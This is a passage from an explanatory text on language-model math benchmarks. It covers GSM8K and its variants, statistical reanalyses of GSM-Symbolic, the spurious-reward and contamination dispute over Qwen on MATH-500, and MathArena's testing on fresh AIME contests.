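Cobbe and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on the worked solutions. Accuracy rose with model size, but so slowly that if the trend had continued, reaching 80% would have taken about $10^{16}$ parameters, some 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out the steps and 5.2% when it had to give the answer directly. Writing out the steps had made GPT-2 less accurate on MATH, but GSM8K's problems are easier, and their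 shorter solutions leave less room for an early mistake. The GSM8K models also had a calculator, which filled in the result whenever a model marked a calculation in the right format.

Cobbe and colleagues' main proposal was a verifier, a second model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. To train it, they had the first model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. Labelling solutions by their final answers is called outcome supervision, and Lightman and colleagues later compared it with labelling every step. Its weakness is that a solution with faulty reasoning is labelled correct if it happens to reach the right answer.

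The 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a model 30 times its size without one. The score rose as the model generated more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger set of solutions is more likely to contain a wrong one that the verifier rates highly.

OpenAI announced that its system scored 55% on a selection of the problems, while a sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. The scores help show how easy the problems are, but they are a poor measure of how close the system was to a child's ability, because the sample was small and the system could choose among many attempts and use a calculator.

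### From 55% to 95%

The extrapolation failed within about two years. *TinyGSM* (2023) reports over 80% on GSM8K with small models. One of them, Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters), improved from 44.6% to 68.2% after training on GSM8K-style problems with Python solutions, all generated by GPT-3.5-turbo, a much larger model. A verifier provided the rest of the gain. As with Minerva on MATH, better training data produced gains that increasing model size alone could not.

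The experiment also shows how a model can become good at a benchmark without training on its test problems. Phi-1.5 was trained on many problems made to resemble GSM8K, so its score may be a weaker measure of how well it solves word problems in another style. By June 2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, about as high as the test's faulty questions allow.

### One problem, changed in several ways

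A benchmark score is informative if a model would do about as well on similar problems it has never seen. The table shows how researchers test this, using altered versions of the toy problem, all invented for illustration.

| Change | Problem after the change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 blocks, 8 animals, 9 rings, 62 toys in all; how many balls? | 14 |
| New problem, same style | A teacher has 4 boxes of 12 pencils, hands out 30 and loses 5; how many are left? | 13 |
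| New numbers | 64 blocks, 47 animals, 38 rings, 297 toys in all; how many balls? | 148 |
| Irrelevant clause | The original, but five of the animals are a bit smaller than the rest | 14 |
| New condition | The original without the total; the balls make up a fifth of all the toys | 12 |
| Corrected reference answer | The original, with a wrong stored answer of 48 replaced | 14 |

A lower score after such a change can have several causes, and individual wrong answers can help tell them apart. A model that answers 14 to the version with new numbers has probably memorised the original. An answer of 446 means that the model added 149 to 297 instead of subtracting, so its method is brittle, meaning that it fails when details change that shouldn't matter. An answer of 158 suggests an arithmetic slip, in which the model lost ten when adding 64, 47 and 38. All three answers are simply marked wrong,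 so the average score doesn't show which mistake the model made.

The new condition makes the problem harder because the solver has to set up an equation for the number of balls, $b = \frac{48 + b}{5}$, which gives $b = 12$. A model may fail simply because the problem takes more skill. A model that fails on one set of numbers may also succeed on the next, so a drop in accuracy over a small number of problems can be due to chance.

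### New problems in the same style

Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, wrote a replacement for the whole test, called GSM1k, and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and then wrote a new one with a given number of steps, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every quality check. The team then kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with larger numbers.

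The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, and Zhang and colleagues tested this in three ways. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and rewarded them for finding the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In a 15-minute test, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones, which suggests that the new set is, if anything, slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weaker evidence because models that old could solve few such problems.

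Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so for a model that solves about 80% of each set, the standard error of the gap is 1.6 points. Chance could therefore explain a drop of 3 points, but not one of 8. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues put more weight on patterns within families of models. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and most Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

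A model overfits a test when it does better on that test than on equally hard new problems. An overfit model can still solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved over half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

To find out whether memorised problems caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to produce the exact text of GSM8K. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. They added the logarithms of these probabilities over a problem and divided by its number of characters, $c$:

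$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A model that trained on the toy problem should assign its wording a higher value than a model that never saw it. Across models, the rank correlation between this value and the drop was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. This number appears as $r^2$ in the abstract but as the correlation itself in the text. The square of the correlation is 0.13, so the link is weak.

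The exceptions suggest that this is because developers can overfit a test by training on similar material or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it, and because a few leaked problems need not raise the score. Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest value of all and its instruction-tuned version the highest, but the two overfitted to a similar degree. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra training in mathematics, was among the most overfitted although its value was fairly low. The Llemma models had high values and a few GSM8K problems in their published training data, but their scores hardly dropped.

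It's less clear why the leading models' scores held up. Their developers may have removed test problems from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards ability because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The inference is reasonable but rests on a single company.

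### New numbers in old problems

Writing a new set of problems takes a lot of work, and the writers have to show that it is as hard as the old set. Changing the numbers in existing problems takes less work and keeps the solution steps the same. In *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, most of them small and freely downloadable, and also made versions with additional clauses.

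| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
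| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names alone made little difference to the averages, but new numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also concluded, much more broadly, that current language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data. The study attracted a great deal of attention, and people usually repeat this broad conclusion. The column for new names and numbers gives it little support for the best models, since GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a point and o1-mini gained slightly.

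### How much of the drop was chance

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) reanalysed these scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Mirzadeh and colleagues had been struck by how much a model's score varied among the 50 sets of 100 problems, but some variation is inevitable. If a model has a 79.1% chance of solving each problem, roughly that of Gemma2-9b-it, its scores on sets of 100 independent problems should have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The observed figure was only 3.0, probably because every set uses the same 100 templates, some of which are always easy for the model and some always hard.

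Chance also affects the measured drop. The score on the rewritten versions is precise because it comes from 5,000 problems, but the original score comes from only 100. Phi-3.5-mini answered 88 of those 100 correctly, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points, so its drop of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors. Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found that three did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant change. When they pooled selected models, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

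Two of the four significant results may come from a copying error. Mirzadeh and colleagues report the same average on the new problems, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although the two scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also have identical figures. Different models are unlikely to match so exactly, so somebody probably copied one row into the other. Gemma-7b accounts for one of the three significant drops and Llama3-8b for the only significant gain.

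But Ivanova and colleagues probably understate the effect for small models. They had no results for individual problems, so they treated the originals and the new versions as unrelated samples. Comparing each original with its own variants makes a real drop easier to detect. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran 20 of the models and made this paired comparison in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026). Eight models showed a significant change, compared with about one expected by chance. Gemma-7b was not among the eight, which supports the suspicion of a copying error.

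Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so they object to treating each answer as a draw with a fixed probability of success. They concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their objection has some merit for individual problems. Gemma2-9b sometimes failed renamed versions of problems it had solved, which is evidence of a brittle method even when the average stays the same. But the objection doesn't support the claim that averages fell for nearly all models, because a claim about averages has to allow for chance.

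### Larger numbers

Even a significant drop might be due to harder arithmetic. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the toy problem, the sample template in *GSM-Symbolic*, cannot generate the original problem. The template sets the total between 100 and 500 and the number of balls between 85 and 200, but the original values are 62 and 14. They measured how well two models add numbers of different lengths, then estimated how often each model would get all three operations right, first with the template's ranges and then with smaller ones that include the original values. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with the smaller ones. That 4.5-point gap is most of the model's drop in the full test, although it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

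Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it. They extracted the equations Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Even this small difference matters because one wrong equation can spoil an answer. In a solution with four equations, the chance of getting all of them right falls from $0.989^4 \approx 95.7\%$ to $0.983^4 \approx 93.4\%$, a difference of 2.3 points, which is a bit less than a third of this model's drop.

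Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the new problems are larger overall. When they corrected for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. It may still be real in those four, but it is no longer good evidence of failed reasoning. They also had the models write short Python programs to do the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop disappeared, which suggests that it had set up the problems correctly and then miscalculated. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, another small model, larger numbers explained little or none of the drop, which appeared only with the original instruction format. Długosz and colleagues attribute it to patterns learned from the training data. All of these models are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

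### Changes that make a problem harder

Some rewrites are meant to be harder. In one of Apple's problems, a phone call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $6 + 25 = 31$ dollars. One added clause lowers the price to \$0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to \$24. A second gives a 25% discount on bills over \$10, which brings it to \$18.

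With both clauses added, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8%. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this as a sign of pattern matching because accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose. But there are more chances to misread a condition or miscalculate in a longer solution, and people also do worse on longer problems. The comparison between models is more informative, because it shows that GSM8K had become too easy to reveal a large difference in ability. GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview scored 94.2% and 94.9% on the full GSM8K test, but they were almost 22 points apart on problems with two more clauses.

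In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues rewrote MATH problems as functions that generate a new, single-use instance for each test. The problem about broken train seats could be written this way. If $k$ of $n$ seats are broken, the probability of ticking exactly those is $1/\binom{n}{k}$, so five broken seats out of nine give $\frac{1}{126}$. Zhang and colleagues report that the results suggested substantial contamination, even for leading models. They also say the method is limited because new numbers cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model that has memorised how to solve the seat problem can pass every version of it.

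In MATH-Perturb, the set by Huang and colleagues, the old solutions no longer work, as in the toy problem with the new condition, so a model can't succeed by reusing them. On this set, o1-mini lost nearly 16 points. Timing people on both versions, using Zhang and colleagues' approach, would help show how much of that drop comes from harder problems. Counting how often a model's wrong answer is exactly what the old method would give would show how much comes from applying a familiar method without checking whether it still fits.

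### Correcting the reference answers

The tests so far check for scores that are too high, but wrong reference answers can also make a score too low. Vendrow and colleagues addressed this with GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of the GSM8K test. They estimated that about 5% of the questions are faulty, or some 66 of the 1,319 test problems. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated 1.7%, or about 22. The gap is plausible because the original check relied on disagreement between solvers, so an ambiguous question could pass if two people read it the same way.

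GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the full test and o1-mini 95.1%, so they missed about 63 and 65 problems, roughly the number of faulty problems in the test. A cleaned test gives a better idea of which model makes fewer real mistakes. But cleaning does not remove contamination, because the sound problems have been public since 2021.

### Irrelevant clauses in 2024 and 2026

The largest drops in the Apple study came from adding clauses that should have no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop on such problems was statistically significant for every model. GPT-4o scored 94.9% with new numbers and 63.1% with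 an added clause, so larger numbers don't explain the drop. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause helped some of the weaker ones but did not restore scores in general.

The disagreement is about whether the answers were unreasonable. School problems rarely mention a fact for no reason, so a solver may take the small kiwis as a hint that they don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this idea on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, drops like those of 2024 reappeared. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept 117. On those, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, not significantly different from zero.

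This is good evidence that models don't get confused by just any extra sentence, but weaker evidence that the original drops were reasonable responses to unclear questions. With only 117 problems, a real drop of a few points could go unnoticed. Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so which clauses counted as irrelevant depended on the model judging them. More importantly, a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous. If language models share a tendency to use every number they see, the filter would remove the clauses that reveal it. One of the rejected clauses says that an item was on sale for €12 last month, and most people would probably ignore that when working out today's price. A test with human solvers would show which clauses are ambiguous.

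The post does not show that models have improved since 2024 either. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o did as well on the filtered clauses as the newer models, so the difference comes from the filter rather than from progress. By 2024, the leading models already scored almost as well on problems with only the numbers changed as on the originals. The unfiltered test suggests that misleading clauses still change the answers of 2026 models in much the same way.

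## MATH-500, Qwen and test problems in the training data

Rewriting a problem tests for memorisation only indirectly, because a lower score can also mean the new version is harder. More direct evidence came from a 2025 dispute over Qwen2.5, a family of freely downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some of these models gained more than 20 points on MATH-500 after training that gave them no information about which answers were right.

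### Rewards for wrong and random answers

The experiments used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to train reasoning models. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem, and a program gives each solution a reward, normally 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A widely used version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

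$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, each of those two gets $+1.73$ and each of the other six gets $-0.58$. If a coin toss decides the rewards instead, correct and wrong solutions both get zero on average, so one would expect such training to achieve nothing.

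In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried six training signals on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in mathematics. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before the experiments.

| Training signal | What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The reference answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 points |
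| One example | The reference answer, on a single training problem | 26.0 points |
| Wrong answers | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | Nothing; each solution has a 50% chance | 21.4 points |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

A score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so chance on the test can't explain any of these gains. For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues took the majority-vote answer to each training problem, kept the problems where it was wrong, and rewarded only solutions that reproduced it. They suggest this helped partly because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was largely sound.

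Other model families responded very differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved clearly only with rewards for correct answers, and Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct only with informative rewards. Random and wrong-answer rewards mostly left these families' scores flat or lowered them. This was a problem for several recent papers that had proposed ways to train models with little or no outside feedback and tested them mainly on Qwen. Shao and colleagues repeated two of these methods and found that they worked reliably on Qwen models but often had no effect on others.

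### Completing a problem from its first half

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. That data came from the web, including code repositories that store benchmark problems next to their solutions. To check, they gave models only the first part of a problem and had them generate the rest.

One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers $n > 1$ for which $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. This requires $2^{24} = (2^k)^n$, so $n$ must divide 24. The divisors of 24 greater than 1 are 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24, so the answer is 7.

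Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model of the same size, the first 40% of the question: "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is". These words don't indicate that the question is about $2^{24}$. The model wrote the rest of the original question word for word, solved it and gave 7 as the answer. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors less than 50, made up five answer choices and picked 16. Qwen scored on both of the study's measures, exact completion of the text and a correct final answer, and Llama scored on neither.

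The table gives the results when models saw the first 60% of each problem.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact completions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct answers | Same model, correct answers with the full text | Llama3.1-8B, exact completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC, 83 problems | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024, 30 problems | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% |
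| Minerva Math, 272 problems | 0.4% | 2.9% | 14.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2025, 30 problems | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

The first column is hard to explain without contamination. Qwen2.5 came out before AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench, and its completion rate on both is zero. Older benchmarks don't always have high completion rates, though. Minerva Math dates from 2022, and the model could complete only one of its problems.

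Longer prompts make lucky guesses easier. Given the first 80% of each problem, even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5% of those in LiveMathBench, probably because many problems end in stock phrases about the form of the answer. Given only the first 40%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of MATH-500 problems.

The rates of correct answers are weaker evidence of memorization. Wu and colleagues contrast Qwen, which correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, with Llama3.1-8B, which answered 2.4%. But Llama solved only 1.6% of the complete problems in the same setting, so it would have scored close to zero whether or not it had memorized them. And once Qwen has restored the missing text, it can work out the answer rather than recall it. A model may also memorize a question without its answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored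 17 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems from 80% of their text, yet solved only four when given the full problems. It also solved four when given only the first 40%. If those were the same four, its few correct answers came from the problems it had memorized best.

### Arithmetic that nobody had published

If leaked problems explain the gains, random rewards should stop working on problems that can't have leaked. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They called the result RandomCalculation. One five-step example is

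$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2.$$

The two squares add up to 8586 and the middle term contributes only about 0.000365. A model would almost never match all the decimals of such an answer, so a reward of 1 or 0 would teach it very little. Wu and colleagues therefore used a graded reward for a model's answer $a$ and the correct value $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5 \cdot \min(|a-b|,\, 1) - 0.5 \cdot \min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b| + \epsilon},\, 1\right)$$

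$\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 scores 0.9998, and an answer of 8580 scores just under 0.5.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, then tested each version on 300 others of the same length. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until its typical answer earned a higher reward than the best of 16 attempts had before training. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the answer format. These gains faded on the ten-step problems. Performance collapsed when the reward favoured wrong answers.

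### Memory or habit

Prompt format can explain part of the gain on MATH-500 without leaked problems or new skill. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with its official chat template, the standard text that marks where the user's question begins and ends, and 72.2% without it. Training with random rewards raised the score of Shao and colleagues' model by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%, about as much as removing the template would have. Training with correct rewards led to 78.5%, about six points above the score without the template.

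Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's habit of writing Python code. The untrained model did this in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although no program ran the code. When asked for the distance between $(2, -6)$ and $(-4, 3)$, it wrote a short script, then the script's supposed output, 10.816653826391969, and finally the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Random rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that change would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59%, nearly half of the gain.

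Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of a detail of GRPO called clipping. To keep training stable, GRPO ignores rewards that would raise a token's probability further once it has risen by, say, 20%, and penalties that would lower it further once it has fallen by 20%. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. It can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02, so it never reaches the upper limit and rewards can always raise it. It can still fall to the lower limit, where penalties no longer lower it. Over many random rewards and penalties, its probability therefore drifts upwards. A token at 0.5 can reach both limits, so it has no such advantage. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance.

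In 2025 the two groups largely agreed on this mechanism but disagreed about what it strengthens. Scores should also rise on new problems where a useful habit helps if the mechanism strengthens that habit, but mainly on leaked problems if it brings out memorised solutions. The AIME results of Shao and colleagues fit the memorisation explanation better. On the 2024 problems, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model's training data, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between $-0.4$ and $+4.5$ points. But each year has only 30 problems, and Shao and colleagues call these results noisy.

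Habit explains other experiments better than memorised answers do. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B start each solution with a sentence announcing Python, its score rose by 15 points without any training, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by more than 21. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also kept its accuracy when the numbers in familiar problems were changed, which a memorised answer can't explain. The use of code doesn't explain all the gains from training, though. When solutions containing Python received no reward, the format reward no longer raised the MATH-500 score, but the wrong-answer reward raised it as much as before.

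The two explanations also overlap. Shao and colleagues found that the model stopped writing code when they retold a problem with a different story, and they suspect it had seen many solutions with code during training. Wu and colleagues found Python in the solutions the model wrote after completing leaked problems. Writing code may be how the model reproduces solutions of a kind it has seen before.

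The arithmetic experiment doesn't separate the explanations as well as Wu and colleagues claim when they conclude that it rules out general mathematical strength as the cause. RandomCalculation is a different kind of task from MATH-500 as well as a newer one. Writing Python without running it may help little with ten steps of arithmetic on long decimals, so the habit explanation doesn't predict a gain there either. A more informative test would split MATH-500 into problems Qwen can complete and problems it can't, then compare the gains from random rewards on the two groups.

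### Replies up to October 2026

Several later studies argue that contamination can't be the full explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) extended the completion test to other tasks and found that models did well on some of them even though they couldn't fill in the missing text of any problem. It argues that a model's existing strength at a task determines whether such unusual training works, and that contamination isn't necessary for it to work.

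Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that random rewards also improved Llama models and QwQ. They calculate that the upward drift from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and that clipping mainly makes its output less varied, which doesn't by itself raise the score. The Llama result matters more, because QwQ comes from the same team as Qwen and may share its training data. It should still be read with caution, because Chen and colleagues tested mostly on MATH-500 and some of their models are distilled (trained on another model's output), which could have passed on test problems. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, whose random-reward training brought no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

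*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for memorised answers inside the model and traced their retrieval to layers 18 to 20, with later layers adapting the result. Strengthening or weakening particular units could raise or lower the part of the performance suspected of coming from memorisation. However, the study counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This can also happen because the model has learned to box its answer or has switched to code, so the criterion partly assumes what the study sets out to explain.

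Shao and colleagues have come closer to their critics' view. They first suggested that training with random rewards brings out useful reasoning learned in earlier training. In the February 2026 abstract, they keep the clipping explanation but write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In the version for the 2026 ICML conference, they recommend that other studies include random-reward runs as a control that a new method should have to beat. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) goes further and uses random-reward training to measure what a model could already do.

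*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, considers the cause of the gains still open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. That seems right, but the evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data is much stronger and doesn't depend on how the dispute ends.

### Looking for leaked problems

The most direct method is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test, as Lewkowycz and colleagues did in a looser form for Minerva. This search misses reworded problems. The problem about $2^{24}$ could be reworded as "Find the number of whole exponents above 1 for which $2^{24}$ equals an integer raised to that exponent." This version shares no two consecutive words with the original, but a model that has learned its solution can answer both. A Chinese translation would share only numbers and symbols with the English text. Searching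 by meaning finds more of these copies, but it also finds problems that merely use the same method, so somebody has to decide which of them count as leaks.

Testing a model with partial prompts doesn't require access to its training data, but it also misses paraphrases and translations. A model that learned a problem in different wording will probably continue it in that wording and fail the exact match. A high completion rate is therefore good evidence of contamination, but a low rate doesn't rule it out. Later training can also lower the rate. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen3-8B-Base, a model from the next Qwen generation, completed 32.0% of MATH-500. Qwen3-8B, which had seen the same problems but was trained further as an assistant, completed 5.8%.

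Likelihood tests, like the one Zhang and colleagues used on GSM8K, measure the probability a model assigns to a problem's exact wording. They can detect exposure even when the model can't recite the whole problem. But the result also depends on how predictable the wording is, so testers need comparable text that the model has certainly not seen. A paraphrase in the training data raises the probability of the original wording only slightly. Reinforcement learning can weaken the signal further. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports one comparison in which a detection score dropped from 73.3 to 66.8 after a model was trained on clean problems.

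Comparing a model's scores on problems from before and after its training can also reveal leaks through paraphrases and translations, since nobody can copy a problem before it exists. But the newer problems may be harder or easier than the old ones. Writing new problems to resemble the old ones, as was done for GSM1k, reduces this mismatch. New problems can also reuse old ideas, which makes a contaminated model look better than it is, and the comparison can't identify which of the old problems leaked.

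For closed models, such as the GPT and Claude series, outsiders can rarely use the other three methods. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it. A likelihood test needs the probability of the text in the prompt, which the companies' interfaces generally don't return. Partial prompts are possible, but the public versions are assistants with a great deal of further training, and the Qwen3 figures show that a low completion rate means little for such models. A developer can search its own data, but outsiders then have to trust the result it reports. Outsiders can still compare scores by date, as long as someone keeps publishing new problems of about the same difficulty.

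## AIME and other yearly competitions

Mathematics competitions produce new problems of roughly the same difficulty every year, so evaluators began testing models on contests that had just taken place.

The most used contest is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for school students who finish in the top 5% on the AMC 12. Each year has two papers of 15 problems, which get harder towards the end. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is easy and lucky guesses are rare. The median student solves four to six problems on a paper. The best go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs.

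AIME also continued to separate models when MATH had almost stopped doing so. Vals AI's AIME leaderboard, which combines the 2024 and 2025 papers, lists GPT-4o at 14.0% and o1 at 71.5%. On the company's MATH-500 test, the two were only 15 points apart.

### How MathArena tests a new contest

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on contests within hours or days of the problems' release. Its first final-answer contests were AIME, HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament) and two other university-run tournaments, BRUMO and CMIMC, with 130 problems in all.

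The team copies the problems from the official source, checks them for typing errors and runs each model with the settings its provider recommends, without tuning anything. Each model attempts every problem four times, and its score is the average. The public leaderboard flags any model that came out after the contest, because it might have trained on the problems.

On a test this small, one marking error changes a score by more than three points. MathArena therefore checks each answer with a computer algebra library and a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a person reads the reply when the two disagree. People also check suspiciously short replies, because the company running the model may have cut them off.

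Testing models on contests is cheap. One run through a contest cost \$4.83 on average for GPT-5, \$7.56 for Grok 4 and \$0.18 for Grok 4 Fast, which scored about as well as Grok 4. All the experiments in the paper cost about \$2,000. Contest organisers already write and check the questions, whereas Humanity's Last Exam needed a \$500,000 prize pool to attract its questions.

### Higher scores on the older paper

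Scores on AIME 2024 were too high, judging by the same models' results on AIME 2025. Balunovic and colleagues used the results of human contestants to adjust for differences in difficulty between the years. They expected a model to reach about the same percentile of students on the 2024 papers as on the 2025 papers. Most models beat that expectation on AIME 2024 by 10 to 20%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a Qwen team model that solved only a third of AIME 2025, beat it by nearly 60%. The same comparison for HMMT, a less prominent contest, showed a much smaller gap.

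Balunovic and colleagues conclude that AIME 2024 is contaminated. Their comparison assumes that models and students find the same problems hard, so a year whose problems happened to suit models would produce a similar gap. But Wu and colleagues also found signs of leaks from AIME 2024 in their completion tests. Some of the excess may instead come from developers choosing settings or model versions by their AIME 2024 scores, which Balunovic and colleagues also count as contamination.

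Score inflation doesn't explain most of the progress on AIME. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, just before that year's contest, and at its strongest setting the model solved 86.7% of the new problems. The top 1% of human participants scored 84.4%, and GPT-4o scored 11.7%.

### New contests with old problems

A new contest can contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, OpenAI's web-search agent, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems, and found similar ones online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem. The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base $b$ these numbers are $b+7$ and $9b+7$, and someone had already asked on the website Quora when the first divides the second. Since

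$$9b + 7 = 9(b+7) - 56,$$

$b+7$ must divide 56 and be larger than 16, so it is 28 or 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and the answer is their sum, 70.

Balunovic and colleagues say that these were mostly easier problems and didn't affect the overall results. All eight AIME problems were among the first ten on their exam, and strong models solve nearly all of those without help. The copies could matter more for a weak model, since eight problems make up 27% of the contest.

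The protection is also temporary. GPT-5 has the highest AIME 2025 score in the study, 95.0%, but the model came out six months after the contest, when the problems and solutions were already public.

### What thirty problems can measure

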